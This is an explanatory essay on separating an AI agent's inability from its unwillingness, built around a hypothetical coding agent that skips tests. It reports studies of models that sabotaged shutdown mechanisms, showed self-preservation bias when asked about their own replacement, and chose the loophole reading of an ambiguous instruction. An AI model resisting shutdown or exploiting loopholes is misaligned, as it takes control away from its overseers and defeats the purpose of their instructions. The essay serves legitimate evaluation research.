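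One reply is that the distinction seldom matters. If an agent has the information needed for X as part of a larger body of information, a little thought or training might be enough to separate it out, and someone worried about what the agent could do should count it as nearly able to do X. But if a prompt or light fine-tuning can get the agent to do X, the evaluator can demonstrate X directly and doesn't need to infer it from Y. The inference is useful mainly where these methods fail, which is also where it is hardest to justify. It could still be right in some of those cases, since people follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and a model might likewise use knowledge in its plans that it can't report in an answer.

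The objection also affects scores built from parts. If an agent has a route to the goal that doesn't use the parts the evaluator tested, its result is weak evidence of whether it used those abilities. Sometimes this will show up as a score above 1. But an agent could also use another route badly and score 0.4, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that had measured too little. Reading the transcripts helps if the agent writes down its method. Otherwise, the evaluator has to look inside the model.

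### Readings from inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with the open model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a complete text map of a small maze and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more crowded with walls. A purely behavioural score can't show whether a model misreads the map or reads it correctly but moves badly.

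The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations just before it began to reason. The better probe identified up to about 76 per cent of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then checked the moves that were wrong on the real map against the reconstructed one, and found that an average of 57.9 per cent were right there. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal as well as it could with an inaccurate internal map.

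That figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real map better than the reconstructed one, so the probe was missing information that the model used. When the researchers altered activations to change the supposed position of the agent or goal, the model's choices changed only if they intervened in all layers at once and at particular places in the text. They haven't established that the decoded map guides the model's moves.

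Reading the agent's activations adds evidence from the run in which the failure occurred. Everitt and colleagues had to infer ability from a separate, smaller task and assume that the agent tried equally hard on both, which isn't necessary here. For the coding agent, researchers could train a probe on sessions where they know whether the agent has registered that a test suite exists, then apply it at the moment when the agent submits an untested patch. A negative reading would suggest that the agent had not registered the option. A positive reading would make that explanation less likely, though it wouldn't show that the agent had considered running the suite. This method requires access to the model's internals.

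### Supplying and corrupting the parts

An evaluator without such access can change what the agent is given and see how its results change. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* with 12 recent models that take images and video as well as text. They divided ten tasks into 46 subtasks and recorded which subtasks depended on which. Before a model attempted a subtask, they gave it correct answers, wrong answers or no answers to the earlier subtasks that subtask depended on.

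On steps that call for reasoning, the models averaged 41 per cent without help and 72 per cent when given correct earlier answers, so more than half of their apparent failures to reason came from earlier mistakes, such as misreading the image. On steps involving space or time, about three quarters of the errors remained, so those errors come mostly from the step itself or from something the researchers didn't list among its requirements. Hu and colleagues produced this difference by supplying the correct answers, whereas Everitt and colleagues would have had to infer it from separate tests.

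They also measured how much of the failure on a whole task disappears when the model receives one correct part:

share of failure removed = (success with the part supplied − success without help) / (1 − success without help)

In one example, supplying a single part raised success from 27 to 65 per cent, which removed 52 per cent of the failures ((0.65 − 0.27) / 0.73). Across the tasks, supplying only the most useful part gave 84 per cent of the gain from supplying every part. That part was rarely the one the model was worst at. In tasks with many interdependent parts, supplying the most useful part gave 76 per cent of the full gain, while supplying the part the model was worst at gave only 36 per cent. An evaluator who finds that the coding agent is bad at reading test output therefore shouldn't assume that this is why it leaves the tests undone.

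Supplying wrong answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial steps, but made 10 of the 12 slightly better at reasoning steps. A wrong answer can't supply the missing fact, so it must help in some other way, perhaps by showing which intermediate question to consider. Correct answers may help partly for the same reason. Hu and colleagues can detect this only because they included wrong answers. An evaluator who supplies parts of a task without that control may mistake a hint about method for missing information.

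For the coding agent, she could put the right test command in the project's notes in some runs, a wrong one in others, and none in the rest, without asking the agent to run the tests. If the agent attempts a test run far more often with either command than with none, mentioning testing is enough to prompt an attempt. If it already makes many attempts with no command in the notes, but succeeds only when the notes contain the right one, it lacked the right command.

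## From "could have" to "preferred not to"

Suppose the evaluator has established that agent A could have run the tests. A ran them in 164 of 200 runs when she asked, in 8 when the prompt didn't mention them, and in 12 when the prompt said that a test suite existed but didn't ask for anything. The test runs in the transcripts are real, nothing in the harness blocks the test program, and A finds the command by itself. She still has to work out what A's inaction shows.

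### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion is that A has a low propensity to run tests in this setting. The 12 successes in 200 told runs are enough to establish this, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3.5 to 10 per cent. The result describes only how often A runs tests with these bug reports, this harness and this prompt wording, and doesn't explain why A omits them.

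A stronger conclusion is that A's behaviour is consistent with some goal. Shah and colleagues count a model's behaviour as consistent with the goal of doing X in a setting if the model does X well there without further tuning. They note that several goals may fit the same behaviour, and their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or desire anything. A's sessions fit "submit as soon as the patch looks finished", "do what the request says and no more" and "keep the session short" equally well. They don't fit "make sure the patch breaks nothing", so the evaluator can rule that goal out, but she can't choose among the others until she finds a situation where they lead to different actions.

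The strongest conclusion is that A has a stable preference for an untested patch now over a tested patch later, and that this preference also explains its choices elsewhere. If so, A should also submit early in other projects, skip the tests when openly offered the choice, and give something up to avoid running them. An evaluator who has only counted omissions hasn't checked any of these predictions.

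### An agent that does what it is asked

The main difficulty is that a single motive, obedience, can explain both of her results. An agent that simply does what its user asks will run the tests when asked and leave them alone otherwise. Similarly, when a taxi driver takes a passenger to the airport, nobody infers that he had been avoiding it until then. An obedient agent doesn't need any view on whether a tested patch is better than an untested one.

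The size of the gap between an agent's instructed and unprompted runs is also misleading, because the gap grows as the agent gets better at following instructions, even if it has no preference about the act. Hoscilowicz provides some evidence of this. He compared two opposite prompt endings, which changed the rate of behaviour such as avoiding shutdown by 79 percentage points in the version of Qwen3 30B trained to follow instructions. In the base version, which lacked that training, the rate changed by only 35 points, from 60 to 25 per cent. The comparison is a little rough because the base models also produced some unusable answers, which he left out of the rates. Still, it suggests that much of a large gap can come from training in following instructions. Hoscilowicz declines to infer intent from such results, because many incompatible accounts of what happens inside a model would fit them.

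In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against a similar mistake in research on scheming, since a system may be able to do something when instructed but show no propensity to do it otherwise. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace replayed videos of sessions with his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing the signs they hoped to see. He also considered a more mundane explanation for Nim's long strings of signs, which was that Nim kept signing until the food arrived. Summerfield and colleagues think earlier researchers went wrong partly because they never stated such a *null hypothesis*, the mundane explanation that the evidence has to rule out.

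For agent A, the null hypothesis should be literal obedience, meaning that A does what the words of the request say and little else. Trying to serve the user's wishes wouldn't explain A's omissions, because a user who asks for a bug fix presumably wants one that works, and an agent with that aim would often test the fix without being asked. The evaluator can check this hypothesis by telling A what the user cares about without asking it to do anything.

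### Habit, effort and permission

Habitual behaviour can be hard to distinguish from goal-directed behaviour. Everitt and colleagues explain that psychologists describe habitual behaviour as automatic and fairly insensitive to the value of its outcome, whereas goal-directed behaviour depends on what an action will achieve. Researchers can therefore tell them apart by changing the value of the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

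One of the experiments by Shah and colleagues happens to do this. An agent in a small grid world earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned nothing but destroyed any monster that ran into it. The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. The researchers describe it as pursuing a partly wrong goal. A habit of picking up shields would look much the same, and the fact that the agent kept collecting them after they stopped being useful is some evidence for habit. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had therefore experienced a world without monsters, did not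 have the problem.

Agent A may likewise have trained on tasks where testing rarely affected the reward. If it skips tests as often for a patch to a payment system as for a spelling correction, its omissions don't depend on the stakes, which suggests habit.

Running the tests also takes extra steps and output. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have fine-tuned models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which can work directly against a task that rewards care. They compare this to people and animals, who always weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. An agent that skips tests to save effort is acting on a preference for short sessions. It would skip any other step of the same length, and it would run a test suite that took a second. A developer who trained it to value tests more would be addressing the wrong preference.

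The told runs also don't show whether A doubts that it is allowed to start programs. The evaluator can rule out this doubt by giving the same broad permission in every run.

### Instructions that conflict

Sometimes an agent omits an act because another instruction seems to forbid it. A's system prompt might include "Make the smallest change that fixes the problem and finish quickly", which a reasonable reader could take as a reason not to run a slow test suite.

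Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines such a case. Palisade Research had reported that several models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down, which might suggest that they preferred to stay on. In DeepMind's version of the experiment, a model had to use a command to fetch a series of maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. The third time it used the command, it received a warning that the next use would shut down the machine. Allowing the shutdown therefore meant failing the maths task. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing one thing about the setup at a time, and counted it as complying only if it used the command again immediately.

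| What the model read | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| The task and the shutdown warning | 7% |
| Also, in advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Also that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also that a newer model will replace it and it will be wiped | 100% |
| The original task, with the shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The measure is strict, since it counts a model that first saved its work as resisting. In the runs with an advance warning where Gemini still didn't comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. DeepMind concludes that unclear priorities explain the resistance and that this environment provides poor evidence of a survival drive, though it doesn't rule one out.

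In the discussion of the write-up, one reader objected that the models had seen that a shutdown would stop them reaching their goal, but had given more weight to an explicit order. On this view, clarifying the order overrides the reasoning without removing it. A respondent distinguished a model that resists shutdown to finish its present task from one that has acquired a general tendency to preserve itself, and argued that the first was enough to explain the results. The objector saw no real difference, because applying the same reasoning to more tasks would produce the general tendency.

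Both descriptions can be right. The last row of the table is the best evidence against a model valuing its continued operation for its own sake, since such a model should resist even when its work is done. But every condition with full compliance also includes an instruction to shut down. A model with a mild preference for staying on and a strong tendency to obey would have shown the same 100% compliance. To test for that preference, researchers would need to offer a shutdown without ordering one, for instance by saying that the work is finished and either choice is fine.

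Clearer instructions don't always have this effect, either. DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, resistance varied widely between models and depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt.

An agent can also exploit an unclear instruction. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models ambiguous requests that conflicted with another goal. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed both possible readings before choosing the one that better served the competing goal. If A's reasoning shows that it considered whether "fix the bug" includes testing and chose the reading with less work, confusion about the instruction is no longer a good explanation for why it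 didn't test.

### Knowing the better action without taking it

An agent may even work out that it should do something, and then do something else. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it in Google's open model Gemma2 27B, using a button game like the one Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-4. A well-known method for such games scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses it, so that little-used buttons get a fair trial. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

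The researchers instructed the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 rounds and compared the model's calculations with the true scores. In 87 per cent of rounds, it correctly identified the button with the highest score. When it had done so, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of these cases, it pressed the button with the best score among those it had already tried, and in the rest it pressed some other button. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent instead of 58.)

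Ignorance can't explain this result, and neither can obedience, because the prompt told the model to act on the scores. A preference for familiar rewards might explain it, but so might a habit, acquired from text or training, of choosing whatever has gone well, which the calculation did not interrupt. The smallest version, Gemma2 2B, showed habit much more clearly. When the researchers filled its record of past rounds with repetitions of one action, it chose that action up to 96 per cent of the time, whatever the reward. The 27B model mostly avoided this error. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it also came close to the standard method's results, so it could choose well among buttons it knew.

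Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, rewarding them according to the outcome of the game. After training, both models fell less far short of the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of buttons the 2B model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates, although it had fallen over the first 10,000. When the record contained few repetitions, the 2B model chose the most frequent action 35 per cent of the time, down from 70 per cent. Adding a one-point bonus during training for pressing each untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent.

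The paper concludes that such training narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers measured the gap in the 27B model and trained only the smaller ones. Their main results show more exploration and better rewards after training, not a closer match between what a model calculates and what it does. All of these models are also small and old by current standards.

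An evaluator can look for evidence of agent A's preferences in its transcripts. Suppose that in 150 of the 188 told runs without a successful test, A writes that it ought to run the suite and then submits its patch. A noticed the option and judged it better, so explaining its behavior by a preference against testing would mean setting aside its own stated judgement. That explanation may still be correct, since written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines an action, but the evaluator should first look at how the harness and the training turn A's conclusions into actions.

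### Tests that separate the motives

Each explanation leads one to expect different changes in A's behaviour.

| Reason for leaving out the tests | A should test more often when | It should make little difference when |
|---|---|---|
| Literal obedience | the request names the tests | the suite becomes faster |
| Habit | something interrupts its routine before it submits | the patch becomes more important |
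| Saving effort | the suite takes one step instead of ten | A receives permission |
| Doubt about permission | the prompt allows any program | the suite becomes faster |
| A conflicting instruction | the evaluator removes it or ranks it lower | the prompt allows any program |
| A knowing-doing gap | the harness makes A act on its own conclusion | somebody explains why tests matter |
| A preference against testing | skipping them costs enough | the same choice has new wording |

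The evaluator can make the test suite take 1, 5 or 20 of A's 50 steps, and try each version with both trivial and important patches. If A tests in 60 per cent of runs with the fast suite and 5 per cent with the slow one, effort explains most of the omissions. If the rate stays near 6 per cent throughout, she should suspect habit, or a preference too strong to show up over her range of step counts.

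She can also tell A what the user values by adding "Last month a patch to this project broke the payment page, and the user lost customers." This doesn't ask for anything, so it shouldn't change what a strictly literal agent does, but an agent that tries to serve the user's interests should test more. Like the earlier statement that a suite exists, the sentence is also a hint. If A tests more often, she therefore can't tell whether it cares about the outcome or has guessed what the user would ask for. If A's testing rate hardly changes, she can rule out the idea that A merely lacked a reason to test.

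Just before A submits, the harness can give it an explicit choice between "submit now" and "run the tests, then submit", in random order, with a note that either is acceptable. This removes most of the influence of obedience, because both options satisfy the request equally well. It also interrupts the routine. If A chooses to test in 180 of 200 sessions, it had no general preference against testing, whatever its earlier omissions suggested. If it chooses to submit without testing in 180, a preference against testing becomes much more plausible, although it may still be a preference for less work. She can check that by making the test suite run instantly and adding a short form that A must fill in to submit an untested patch. If A still skips the tests, it is doing extra work to avoid them, which a preference for less work wouldn't explain.

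A preference about outcomes should survive a change in how the evaluator describes them. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulation where they were running out of energy and could attack each other or share. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials with the default prompt and 16.7 per cent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. These percentages fit six trials per condition, which would mean five attacks with the default prompt and one with the game prompt. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the attacks depended more on how the prompt described the situation than on what was at stake.

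A more systematic test keeps the facts the same and changes only the agent's role. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model whether to replace a deployed system with a new one. In one version the model is the deployed system, and in the other it is the candidate. The paper counts a case as biased if the model recommends keeping the deployed system when it is that system, but replacing it when it is the candidate. Facts that favour one system should favour it in both versions, so a reversal must come from the role. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 per cent better, which suggests that a large enough improvement outweighs it, as one would expect of a real but weak preference. However, the model may also be acting out the part that the prompt assigned to it, and swapping the roles can't distinguish that from a preference.

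**Other environments.** If A prefers untested patches, the evaluator should be able to predict its choices in programming languages, harnesses and kinds of checking that she hasn't tried yet. She could do as Brown and Young did with their maze agents, and fit a ranking to some of A's choices, then test it on the rest. The options might be submitting immediately, running a formatter, running part of the suite and running all of it, offered in every possible pair. It is reasonable to say A has a preference if one ranking predicts nearly all of the remaining choices under several prompts. If each harness needs its own ranking, A has only tendencies specific to each harness.

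### An update for agent A

She can make a rough estimate from the told runs alone. Suppose she starts with even odds that A notices the suite and abstains, for whatever reason, or that it merely fails to notice the suite. If A notices and abstains, she expects a result about as low as 12 in 200 with probability 0.7. If A merely fails to notice, telling it about the suite should have raised its rate a great deal, so she gives such a low result a probability of 0.1, to allow for A also missing the sentence about the suite. The ratio of 0.7 to 0.1 makes the odds 7 to 1 that A notices and abstains, a probability of 87.5 per cent.

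The result depends on both estimates. If she thinks A is quite likely to overlook a sentence in a long prompt and raises 0.1 to 0.35, the odds are only 2 to 1.

More importantly, "notices and abstains" covers motives that have little in common. Suppose for simplicity that there are three, literal obedience, saving effort and a preference against testing, with prior probabilities of 25, 15 and 10 per cent. Under each of them, she gives the low rate in the told runs a probability of 0.7. The result therefore raises the probability of all three by the same factor, and their ratios don't change.

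Suppose she runs another experiment where the test suite takes a single step and the prompt mentions the customers lost to a broken patch, and A again hardly ever tests. She might give this result a probability of 0.8 under a preference against testing, 0.3 under obedience, and 0.1 each under saving effort and failure to notice. Obedience gets 0.3 because a very literal agent could ignore the remark about customers.

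| Explanation | Before (%) | After the told runs (%) | After the further test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to notice | 50 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| Literal obedience | 25 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| Saving effort | 15 | 26.3 | 8.5 |
| Preference against testing | 10 | 17.5 | 45.2 |

After the told runs, the evaluator has nearly ruled out that A failed to notice, but she would probably be wrong to conclude that A preferred not to test. After the further test, preference and obedience are about equally likely, and the natural next step would be to give A an explicit choice. The calculation also assumes that the two results are independent. They aren't if A ignores background sentences in general, because that quirk would have produced both results.

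### Measuring propensity apart from ability

Evaluators could avoid some of this work if they could measure a propensity directly, on a scale that applies to many tasks. The hill-shaped formula by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is an attempt at this. Its full form, with θ as the agent's propensity and r as half the distance between the task's limits l and u, is

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)², where a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

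The adjusted slope a′ makes the sides steeper for narrow ranges, which keeps the chance of success at both limits close to one half.

The paper explains the limits with an agent that likes red things and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight liking for red makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the agent chooses correctly unless its liking is much stronger. Suppose the scale runs from −3 for an extreme liking for blue to +3 for an extreme liking for red, and a is 1. The limits are −3 and 0 for the close pair and −3 and 2 for the other. An agent with a mild liking for red, θ = 1, then picks the better pot about 14 per cent of the time in the close pair and 85 per cent in the other. Varying the difference in money shows how strong a bias is, which a single pair of pots could not do.

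To estimate θ, one gives a model many such questions and finds the value that makes its right and wrong answers most probable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: liking red over blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to pronounce on things one doesn't know. They kept the questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a bias rather than a lack of ability. They then tested twelve models without a system prompt and with seven system prompts, which ranged from requesting an extreme bias one way to requesting an extreme bias the other way.

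Without a prompt, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 had an estimate of −2.79 for risk aversion, meaning it strongly sought risk, whereas several others were close to neutral. With the prompts, the measured propensity usually followed the instructed one closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and propensity. But the correlation for introversion was only 0.60 in GPT-4o and 0.12 in Nemo.

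These correlations raise the problem of obedience again. A model that becomes reckless because it was prompted to has shown that it can follow the prompt, and the high correlations mainly confirm that the scale detects such changes. Only the estimate without a prompt is relevant to a question like the one about agent A. Even that estimate is limited, because the questions include a stated aim. An agent may answer correctly because it is obeying that aim, while having some leaning of its own that it would follow if no aim were stated.

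The researchers also tested whether propensities help to predict success. They trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, first from the abilities each question demands and then from its propensity demands as well. They measured accuracy as the chance that the classifier rates a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing. On questions where models had to recognise that a text didn't contain the answer, adding ultracrepidarianism raised average accuracy from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding propensities made no clear difference when the classifier had trained on the same benchmarks (a gain of 0.0015). On benchmarks it hadn't trained on, adding them raised accuracy by 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 models. These gains are real but small, as expected for exam-style questions. The researchers expect propensities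 to matter more in long tasks where an agent acts by itself, and A leaves out its tests in a task of this kind.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power, with 8,376 questions. Each question states a goal and offers an action that serves it, an action that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for another reason. The scale is based on what overrides a bias. Moderate incentives do at level 1, only very high stakes do at level 2, and nothing does at level 3. An evaluator could write a similar scale for testing, on which an agent at level −1 skips the tests when little depends on them and an agent at level −3 skips them even if the company will go bankrupt.

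The battery has not yet produced an estimate for any AI system. One language model wrote the questions, and another judged which levels of the propensity would lead to the right answer. The judgement matched the intended range exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. The paper acknowledges that this checks only consistency, since nobody knows the true ranges. Conscientiousness and conformity, the two propensities closest to A's case, have some of the smallest sets of questions, with 72 and 48 respectively, compared with 420 for many of the others.

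In both sets of questions, the model also chooses between options that somebody has already written out. Agent A might choose "run the tests" every time in such a questionnaire and still submit its next patch untested, just as Gemma2 calculated the right button and pressed another. To measure A's propensity to test, the evaluator would have to build the varying costs and stakes into whole coding sessions and let A find the options itself.
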